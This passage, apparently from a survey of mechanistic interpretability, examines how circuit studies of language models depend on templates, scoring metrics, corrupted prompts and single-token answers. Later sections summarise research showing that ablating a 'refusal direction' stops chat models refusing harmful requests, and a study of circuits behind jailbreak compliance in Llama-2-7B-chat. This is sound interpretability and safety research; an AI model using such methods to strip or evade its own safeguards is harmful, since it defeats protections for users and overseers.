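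Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger than those for common words. Taken alone, these results could be read as evidence that language models have a special mechanism for rare words.

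But two circuits from the same band didn't overlap much either, even though their datasets used the same kind of words. In the largest model, they shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Still, a circuit was on average almost exactly as accurate on another dataset from its band as on its own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model.

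Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences between bands mattered:

- They took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If the additions did something specific to rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. Instead they raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model.
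- They took the model's vector at the last position from a prompt in one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every combination of bands, almost exactly as often as with two prompts from the same band.

Swapping vectors is probably the weakest of these tests. Late in the network, the vector at the last position may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The tests on edges give more direct evidence about the mechanism.

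A test that finds no difference might be insensitive. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. When applied to the frequency bands, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they didn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

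They repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement, with common and rare nouns as subjects. The circuits again looked different and transferred broadly. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they used a single sentence structure.

### Which tests can separate the two readings

The overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether they implement the same mechanism. Pythia's copying circuits overlapped little but were interchangeable. Rai and colleagues report median overlaps of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all, so overlap barely predicts how a circuit will do on other prompts. This also weakens Wu and colleagues' main result, a near-zero overlap on agreement templates. That overlap is far lower than any in the Pythia experiments and may well reflect separate mechanisms, but they support it with only one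 exchange of circuits, which partly worked.

Testing a circuit on the other prompts is more informative, though it can mislead in both directions. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the bigger circuits contained most of what the smaller ones used. A one-way failure therefore doesn't establish that there are two mechanisms. Such failures occurred in 86 of the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested. They fixed circuit size, which rules out that cause, but an edge that matters for a hard variant could still fall just below the cutoff for an easy one. They accept that in a one-way case one mechanism may contain the other.

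A circuit can also transfer for a bad reason. The published IOI circuit did better on the double-"Mary" prompts than the circuit Nainani and colleagues built for those prompts, because the ablation had removed the confusing information. Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls, so this would be a successful transfer by their rule.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best remaining evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. Four of them are IOI pairs, with at least one in each of the three models. That is a small number, but IOI is the most studied behaviour in the field.

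The most useful experiment would repeat the full set of Pythia tests with templates in place of frequency bands. It would extract several circuits for each template to check how much they vary by chance, then add the edges specific to one template to the shared ones and see whether they also help on the other templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran these tests on word frequency, where they had less reason to expect separate mechanisms.

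A circuit found on one set of prompts may hold only partly on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Franco and colleagues, which traced IOI prompt by prompt in GPT-2 small and two other models and found that the circuits cluster into families that follow the templates. The same name-mover head could receive quite different signals in different templates and still perform its usual function. If so, the question of whether two templates use the same circuit has no single answer, because the heads are the same but the information passed between them differs.

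### What a template selects

A prompt template selects a behaviour, and it can also select just one of the ways the model produces that behaviour. This happened in the IOI study, even though the work was careful. All 15 of its templates repeat exactly one name, so the rule "discard the repeated name" fits every prompt, and sampling more prompts from the templates could not have exposed the cases where it fails. The list of heads has held up on the double-"Mary" prompts, which repeat both names, but the three-step algorithm, which is easier to remember and cite, has not.

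Adding templates to the dataset doesn't solve the problem if the researcher still looks for a single circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama with a deliberately mismatched dataset, half addition and half entity binding. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of 92% on addition and −17% on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding alone scored 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. The circuit for the mixture scored 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. Only 2% of its edges were missing from both of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. Its high faithfulness did not reveal this, and a dataset that averages over many sentence frames could hide separate mechanisms in the same way on a smaller scale.

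One proposed remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. The method scores every edge for each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores and finds one circuit per group. It separated a mix of IOI and sequence-completion prompts without any labels. Within a single task, it worked for the clearest cases, the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. It put at least 87% of their examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random sorting. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

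The method no longer assumes that a task has one circuit, but researchers still have to specify how many groups to look for and work out what the prompts in each group have in common. In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written. Wu and colleagues go further and suggest defining a task as whatever set of prompts engages the same circuit. That would stop researchers from imposing their own categories on the model, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to tell in advance which templates belong together.

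These studies also keep some of the original filters. Rai and colleagues tested each model only on tasks it does reasonably well, which left GPT-2 small with only IOI and sequence completion. They ran addition only on Llama, because the tokenizers of the other two models split most of the numbers into several tokens. In all three of the 2026 studies, the score depends on a single predicted token. The studies therefore measure how well a circuit holds across different prompts with one-token answers, not across the wider range of ways people use a language model.

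## What do the score and the corrupted prompt leave out?

The score and the type of corrupted prompt both limit what a circuit study can find, and testing the circuit on new templates changes neither. In indirect object identification (IOI), they narrow the question to whether "Mary" or "John" comes next, but GPT-2 small must compute more than that to complete the sentence. Averaging over prompts also hides how unevenly the circuit performs even on this narrow question.

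### What the subtraction cancels

Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 and an average probability of 49% for "Mary". On a prompt that matched both averages, about half of the probability would go to words other than the two names, and the logit difference does not measure that half.

Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of every name, and a researcher removes it. "Mary" and "John" both lose 2, so the logit difference is still 3.56. But the probability of "Mary" falls from 49% to about 12%, and words other than the two names now get about 88%. The model would probably no longer write a name, yet by this score it does the task as well as before.

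The score therefore can't show how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an advantage, because it separates the choice between two names from what they call the "is the next token a name?" circuit. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that raises all names equally may be important but shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit. That is reasonable if the question is how the model chooses between two names, but it is less reasonable to say that such a circuit explains how the model completes the sentence, because the model also has to predict that a recipient follows "gave a drink to".

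The logit difference is also useful because it is close to a sum of what the components contribute, and it reveals components that push against the right answer, which probability can miss. Zhang and Nanda showed this by copying each head's clean output into a run on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink. There the original answer, "Mary", had a probability of only about 3%, so no head could lower it by more than about 3 percentage points. A head counted as detected if it lowered the probability by about 2.7 points, two standard deviations below the average effect. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 2.2 points and was missed. The logit difference revealed both negative name movers.

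When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names for the corrupted prompt, the original answer had an initial probability of 0.05%. With that prompt, they missed both negative heads when they scored by probability but still found them when they scored by logit difference.

However, a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" was 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that made the two logits equal would bring the difference to 0 and appear to recover half of the gap, even if it restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the logits of the individual answers, though they still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

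The logit difference is also less useful for judging a finished circuit than for finding its parts. Negative heads lower it, so a circuit that leaves out some helpful heads and all the negative ones can match the full model, as the naive IOI circuit did. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the whole output of the circuit with that of the model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

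KL divergence = sum over all words of P(word in model) × ln[P(word in model) / P(word in circuit)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and any mismatch, in either direction, counts against the circuit. Its drawback is that it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

### What the corrupted prompt holds fixed

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", their main options are:

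| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Who gives the drink | The recipient's name and position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The recipient's name but not the position |
| Mary and John … Alice | The giver's name no longer repeats | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice and Tom … Bob | All the names | Everything that depends on the names |

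None of these changes the words "went to the store" or "gave a drink to". A component that responds only to the grammar does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the grammar constant. They averaged each head's output separately for each template because a given position has different grammatical roles in different templates. They explain that these averages remove the specific name a head outputs but keep the fact that it is outputting a name. The 87% faithfulness score comes from testing the circuit while the components outside it still supplied these averages, so the circuit never had to work out that a name was due.

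A study of how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next would need a corrupted prompt that calls for another kind of word, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John drove the car to", and a score that compares names with other words.

Another option is to replace the averages with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and averages if it should only choose which name. But zero isn't a neutral value for a model, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tested circuits with zeros, repeated its main experiments with averages.

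Miller and colleagues illustrated the choice with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection must be part of the circuit. Patching it from another prompt does no harm, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. Both answers are correct for their own test. An earlier study had searched for the circuit by patching but compared the results with the circuit defined by zeroing, so the search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same intervention for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

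A more practical example comes from a Python task given to OpenAI's sparse models. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, but the name differed between pairs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching within pairs would therefore completely miss the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt, even though the model can't do the task without it.

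### Changing the corruption changes the circuit

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its starting vector. With probability as the score, replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the duplicate-token heads. Noise detected two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate-token head. All of these heads belong to the published circuit, so each method missed part of it. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every combination of method and score found all three name movers.

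Noise may also disrupt the mechanism a study is trying to observe. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the recipient. With noise on the second "John", they gave 26% to the recipient and 21% to the giver. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' outputs then recovered about half as much of the logit difference as it did when names were replaced instead. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so they recommend replacing words where possible.

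This matters for factual recall because Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise and measured effects by probability in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiments in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. Switching to the logit difference also weakened the concentration at the last token of the subject. With replaced subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratio fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the original result is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Still, the picture of facts stored at one token in one band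 of layers depends partly on how Meng and colleagues measured it.

A corrupted prompt can also supply an answer. Miller and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays by replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport. The circuit got 0% right. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Patched activations do worse than guessing because they carry the wrong sport. Google DeepMind was trying to locate where the model looks up the sport, not to find the complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute its account.

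These problems continue in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studied circuits for a Python documentation task, where the model must name a function's next parameter. When it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages instead of patching it, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under different tests generally kept most of the model's connections. This suggests that the choice of test matters more for smaller circuits, which are the ones researchers most want to find.

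The choice doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model following examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Replacing the outputs of the heads responsible with zeros, averages or prompt-specific values returned the model to ordinary addition on every problem. The result may be so stable because the model either adds one or doesn't. That fits Heimersheim and Nanda's view that the choice of score matters less for confirming a circuit than for exploring a model, where partial effects count.

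### What an average hides

If we apply Wang and colleagues' reported standard deviation of 40% to the mean logit difference of 3.56, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 2.1 to 5.0. The model favours the right name by about 8 to 1 at the lower end and 146 to 1 at the upper end, compared with 35 to 1 at the mean.

The faithfulness score in the IOI paper compares the model's average logit difference over all the prompts with the circuit's, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit looks perfect even though it is off by 1 on each prompt. A peer reviewer of the paper objected to the mean logit difference and pointed to the mean absolute difference as the alternative, which is 1 in this example.

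One argument for the plain average is that some of the variation between prompts may be noise, which an explanation of why a model does well needn't account for. But an explanation of the model's failures does need to account for variation between prompts. The IOI circuit reproduced few of GPT-2 small's mistakes, and its average score didn't reveal this.

Miller and colleagues went through the choices behind the 87% figure one at a time:

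- **Connections or heads:** Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100%.
- **Averages or patches:** Patching from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than averages over many of them, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
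- **Positions:** Ignoring the token positions in the published circuit, and replacing components at every position, lowered the score.
- **The prompts behind the averages:** The score rose as the number of three-name prompts increased. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template.
- **Word order:** The circuit scored higher on prompts that name the giver first.

Under some combinations, the score was above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that such results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to a different one. Even the test of connections at specific positions, which best matches the published hypothesis, scored above 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so faithfulness scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

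The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. Dividing first gives 75% and 300% for the two prompts above, an average of about 188%, whereas averaging first gave 100%. Miller and colleagues saw the same effect in the real IOI data, where averaging the percentages gave substantially higher results. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

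Wu and colleagues argue that those extreme scores, which looked alarming in 2024, are largely harmless. They found that the worst scores come from prompts on which the model's own score barely changes between the corrupted and clean versions, so dividing by that change inflates small errors. This explains the extreme scores well, but it is a weaker explanation of the wide range among ordinary prompts, where the model's own score isn't close to zero.

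### Testing circuits on their worst prompts

The KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's score, so it avoids this problem. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used it to look for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, they ran all million pairs of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, patching everything outside the circuit from the corrupted prompt.

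In the table, "any pair" means the corrupted prompt could differ in every slot of the template, including the place and the object. "Matched pairs" differ only in the details that the original studies changed, such as the names in IOI.

| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
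| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of less than one in a million.

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small's first choice was "Tiffany", but the circuit's top choices were "them", "the" and "Daniel". The corrupted prompt in this pair ended "Daniel gave a drink to", after a sentence about Samuel and Adam. "Them" naturally completes that sentence, since Daniel could be giving the drink to both others. So the three-name prompt probably affects whether the model predicts a name, and the patched components seem to have carried the prediction for that prompt into the circuit's output. The logit difference between "Tiffany" and "Sean" would not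 reveal this error, because the circuit predicted neither name.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their ten worst pairs also fit another explanation. In all ten, someone with a man's name gives something to someone with a woman's name, while the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. Four of the objects are basketballs, and half of the pairs share the same corrupted prompt. Components that track gender could be responsible, but ten examples can't settle that.

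Matching the pairs cut the average divergence for IOI from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the divergence came from changing the place and object as well as the names. Whether the harder test is unfair depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder test because the published algorithm uses only the names, so the place and object shouldn't matter. Even with matched pairs, the worst IOI case was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst prompts, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or output a name from the corrupted prompt.

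The greater-than circuit did much better. On its ten worst pairs, its top answer always matched the model's. The worst cases were also predictable. Their clean prompts had a late year such as 1694, which leaves only a few valid answers, and their corrupted prompts had a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. So a circuit for a narrow task can pass a demanding test on its own template, but this doesn't show whether it would pass on other templates.

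Researchers have since adopted some of these stricter measures, but not consistently. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured their circuits' KL divergence, the probability of the right word, and how often that word ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. They also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 circuits beat every random set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still compares averages over the whole dataset and replaces everything outside the circuit with mean values.

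*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much circuits vary with the sample of prompts and, separately, with the choice of corrupted prompt. In all its experiments, KL divergence was highly correlated with the paper's main measure of a circuit's error. The choice between these two measures may therefore matter little when judging a circuit's average performance, but a correlation between averages can't show how a circuit behaves on its worst prompts.

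## How are behaviours studied when the answer is longer than one token?

Even with a different template, score or corrupted prompt, a circuit study still explains only one prediction, but people mostly use language models to write longer text. Wu and Barez, who presented their method at ICML 2026, write that all existing circuit discovery methods focus on single-token outputs and that no study has fully solved the problem of longer outputs.

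A long answer takes many forward passes, and a patch that changes one token also changes the input for every later token. The fast search tools use gradients to estimate how tiny changes would affect the score, but gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, because a tiny change to the logits either changes the token or does nothing. Testing connections one at a time avoids gradients but is slow. Wu and Barez report that this took about five hours for a single indirect object identification (IOI) prompt in GPT-2 large, compared with less than ten seconds for the gradient methods.

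Longer answers are also harder to score, because many wordings are acceptable and there is no single wrong answer whose score can be subtracted. Researchers have several ways around these obstacles, most of which bring back a short answer or a simple contrast in some form.

### Spelling out the answer one token at a time

Acronyms were among Redwood Research's favourite candidates for a circuit study, and they are about the shortest answers that take several predictions. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". As far as they knew, this was the first circuit study of a behaviour that takes several consecutive tokens.

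"How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?" treats each three-letter acronym as three one-token tasks. The prompt for the third letter already contains the first two, so "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" should continue with "L". The score is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the strongest wrong capital letter. It averaged 2.22, which corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 for the right letter over the strongest wrong one.

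The tokenizer again restricted the sample. Each noun had to split into a capital letter and a remainder, which left 381 of 6,775 common nouns. Each acronym had to split into three single letters, which left 2,740 of 17,576 combinations, and García-Carrasco and colleagues then dropped those containing Q, U or X. GPT-2 reads a common string such as "ABC" as one token, so requiring three tokens skews the sample toward rare acronyms. The researchers wanted rare acronyms such as "WVZ" because the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

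Eight heads were enough to match the full model's score when the output of every other head was replaced with an average. Four of them, the letter movers, attend to the capital letter needed next and copy it. Five (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) also belong to the published IOI circuit, and 8.11 belongs to the greater-than circuit. Studying a longer answer therefore turned up mostly heads from known circuits, and the task was again a copying task in which MLPs seemed not to matter.

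The model's method changes from one letter to the next. For the second and third letters, the model relies on the letter it has just written to find its place. Corrupting the earlier letters lowered the score more than corrupting the earlier words did.

The first letter has no predecessor, so the model needs another way to find the first word. Attention to the start-of-text token generally falls with distance from it, which gives the model a rough measure of position. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped both these attention values and the vectors that encode position between the first and third words. The main letter mover, head 8.11, then mostly attended to the third word when predicting the first letter. Swapping only the position vectors made almost no difference. A study of the first letter alone would have found this mechanism but missed the one that matters more for the second and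 third letters.

The score compares only capital letters, and the prompt supplies the opening bracket and every earlier letter. The circuit therefore doesn't explain why the model starts an acronym, what it does after a wrong letter or how it determines when to close the bracket.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed two general scores for answers of several tokens. Both use the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the patched model's. For an answer of two tokens they are:

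next-token score = divergence at token 1 + divergence at token 2, given the right token 1

joint score = divergence at token 1 + average divergence at token 2 over every token 1 the model might write

The first score generalises the approach used for acronyms, because it assumes that the earlier tokens are correct. The second doesn't make that assumption, but it soon becomes impractical as answers get longer, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible first tokens and each extra token multiplies the number of sequences by 50,000.

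Sun used the next-token score to study addition in Gemma 2 2B, with numbers of up to eight digits. The circuits fell into about five families, depending on how many digits each number had. In some cases accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first. A looser threshold for how similar two circuits must be to count as the same put them all in one family, so the model seems to use a common core of components whose importance changes with the length of the numbers.

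### Letting the first token stand for the rest

A refusal can take many forms, so it has no right token at each position. But chat models tend to begin refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took advantage of this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they listed the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "As", and computed:

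refusal score = ln P(first token is on the list) − ln P(first token is not on the list)

A refusal score of 0 means that the model is equally likely to begin its response with a listed token or some other token. Arditi and colleagues found candidate directions by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. The refusal score helped them choose among the candidates without generating and grading a full response for each. They then tested the chosen direction on complete responses. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

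That study used the first token as a search tool and based its main claim on the generated text. The first-token score alone would be weaker evidence, because "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", and a response that begins with "Sure" can say nothing useful.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of a patch by the logit difference between the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. This metric has the same form as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in the indirect object identification task.

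A similar score can work in the middle of a text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents, where a sentence can end with a full stop or continue with a citation. Its score is the logit of an opening square bracket minus the logit of the full stop. To reduce noise, the study kept only prompts that share one template and on which the model made clearly opposite choices with a relevant document and with a distracting one. These filters closely resemble those of the classic studies. The score shows whether the model starts a citation, but not which document it cites or whether that document supports the sentence.

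There is some evidence that the first token influences the answer that follows. *COMPASS* (2026) identified the opening tokens that tend to precede right answers to short maths questions, then selected the heads that push the model towards them. Steering only these heads, by adding a fixed vector to their outputs, consistently improved accuracy in three open-weight models. Steering the heads whose activations best revealed whether an answer was correct brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. This supports using the first token to find heads to steer, though it doesn't explain how the model works out the answer after a good opening.

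### Turning the task into multiple choice

Researchers can also pose the question as multiple choice, so that the model answers with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter.

The standard tools worked at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues found a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the choice of letter, including heads that attend to the right letter and raise its score. These heads seemed partly to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the options had random labels instead of A to D.

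Multiple choice made a wide range of knowledge accessible to circuit analysis, but Lieberum and colleagues explained only how Chinchilla gets from an answer to its letter label. The model doesn't need that step when someone asks the same question directly.

In multiple-choice tasks, whether a study finds more than label matching depends on the corrupted prompt. Wu and Barez point out that MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, corrupts these prompts with changes such as replacing the labels A to D with 1 to 4, and they argue that the resulting circuits mostly match labels. Their own corrupted prompts keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit has to capture how the question relates to the options.

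With these prompts, circuits containing 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B scored about 0.6 on MMLU questions, where 1 means the circuit matches the model exactly. Wu and Barez built ten circuits for each question, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and kept the best. Picking the best of ten favours lucky circuits, but luck can't explain the whole result, because on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections.

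Even a perfect circuit of this kind would explain only how a model recognises a good answer among four. The model may need other steps to produce the answer without seeing it or to give reasons for it.

### Tracing one word inside a longer text

Anthropic's attribution graphs also explain one token at a time, but the token can come from the middle of text the model is writing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes the method, which relies on a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

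To explain a token, researchers replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. They keep the attention patterns from the original run and add a correction for the transcoder's errors, so the substitute matches the model's output on that prompt. Because attention is fixed, one feature's influence on another is linear. Researchers can then trace the token's logit back through the features to the words of the prompt, and remove the features and connections that contribute little.

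In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for that word that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they also inserted features for "green", the new line ended in "green".

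Rhyme planning in couplets is the best case for studying longer text through single tokens, because changing the plan altered the whole line in a predictable way. The second line has to end in a rhyme, so researchers know which token to trace and what a plan would look like. If a model plans the conclusion of an argument, the plan may not show up in any particular word.

The graphs also have limitations. Wu and Barez object that substitutes such as transcoders often reproduce a model's activations poorly and may not capture its real mechanisms. The correction term makes the output right, but nobody has interpreted what it contains. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

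### Scoring more of the response

A study can also extend the score beyond the first token. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the connections that lead Llama-2-7B-chat to comply with harmful requests in prompts altered to get around its safety training. They removed this circuit, 5% of the model's connections, only while the model wrote its first token, then let the intact model continue. The table shows how often the model refused on two sets of prompts.

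| Change to the first token | Refusals, first set | Refusals, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Circuit found by scoring one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Circuit found by scoring three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

Mehrbod and colleagues found a more useful circuit when they scored three tokens instead of one. With 50 test prompts, the difference was about six prompts in the first set and 13 in the second, so the second result is more convincing. When they removed the circuit for the whole response, the model wrote nonsense, and they didn't check whether removing it harms the model on ordinary requests.

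Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score entire responses. They argue that a single token can capture narrow behaviours but not sycophancy or style, which are spread over many tokens. To study style, for example, they ask a model "What is time?" with an instruction to answer in prose or in verse, and record both responses. They then run the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and calculate:

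effect of the head = ln P(verse response) − ln P(prose response)

Both probabilities are for the prose prompt with the head patched. The responses are fixed texts, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. The calculation doesn't subtract the value without the patch, but that value is the same for every head, so the ranking of heads doesn't change.

Small effects add up in such a score. If a patch made each of the eight tokens in a short line of verse 10% more probable, the change would be easy to overlook at any one token, but the whole line would become 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as probable.

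Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviours: refusal, sycophancy and verse. They tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, and steered the highest-ranked attention heads. They used another model to judge whether the new responses showed the intended behaviour and were relevant and fluent. When they steered only a small share of the heads, their method of choosing heads consistently did better than choosing them by probing.

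The score still depends on one poem and one piece of prose, so a head can rank highly because it makes the words of that poem more probable, even if it has little to do with verse in general. Averaging over 50 pairs reduces this problem. The prompts in a pair also differ at a single token, such as "love" or "hate" in a request for feedback on a haiku, so the method only works for behaviours that one word can switch. It ranks the heads but does not show what they pass to each other.

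*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) comes closer to a circuit than ranking heads does. It develops a form of activation patching for several tokens to explain how steering makes a model refuse. Steering vectors constructed in different ways worked through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The vectors mostly changed what attention heads copy and had little effect on where they attend. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% across three families of models. However, these results explain how an added vector causes refusal, and the model may use other steps when it refuses without steering. Refusal is also unusually easy to recognise in a long text.

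When there is no contrasting response, Sun proposes using padding as the comparison. The model writes a response, and researchers then run the model on that response while copying in activations from a run in which padding replaces it. This finds the components needed to reproduce the response. But a response contains grammar, facts and tone as well as the behaviour of interest, and this comparison can't separate that behaviour from the rest. *RelP* (2025), which introduces another circuit-finding method, leaves free-form text and tasks without a known contrasting prompt to future work.

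### Resampling the text

Another approach is to test which parts of the text, rather than which heads and MLPs, affect the result. This suits reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied solutions to maths problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from the point just before it, so that the model could write something else there. A sentence mattered if the final answers differed from those the model gave when it kept the sentence.

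In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The right answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The sentence that turned the model towards 19 was a proposal to calculate the number's decimal value. Across problems, the sentences that mattered most tended to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step, while routine calculation mattered less.

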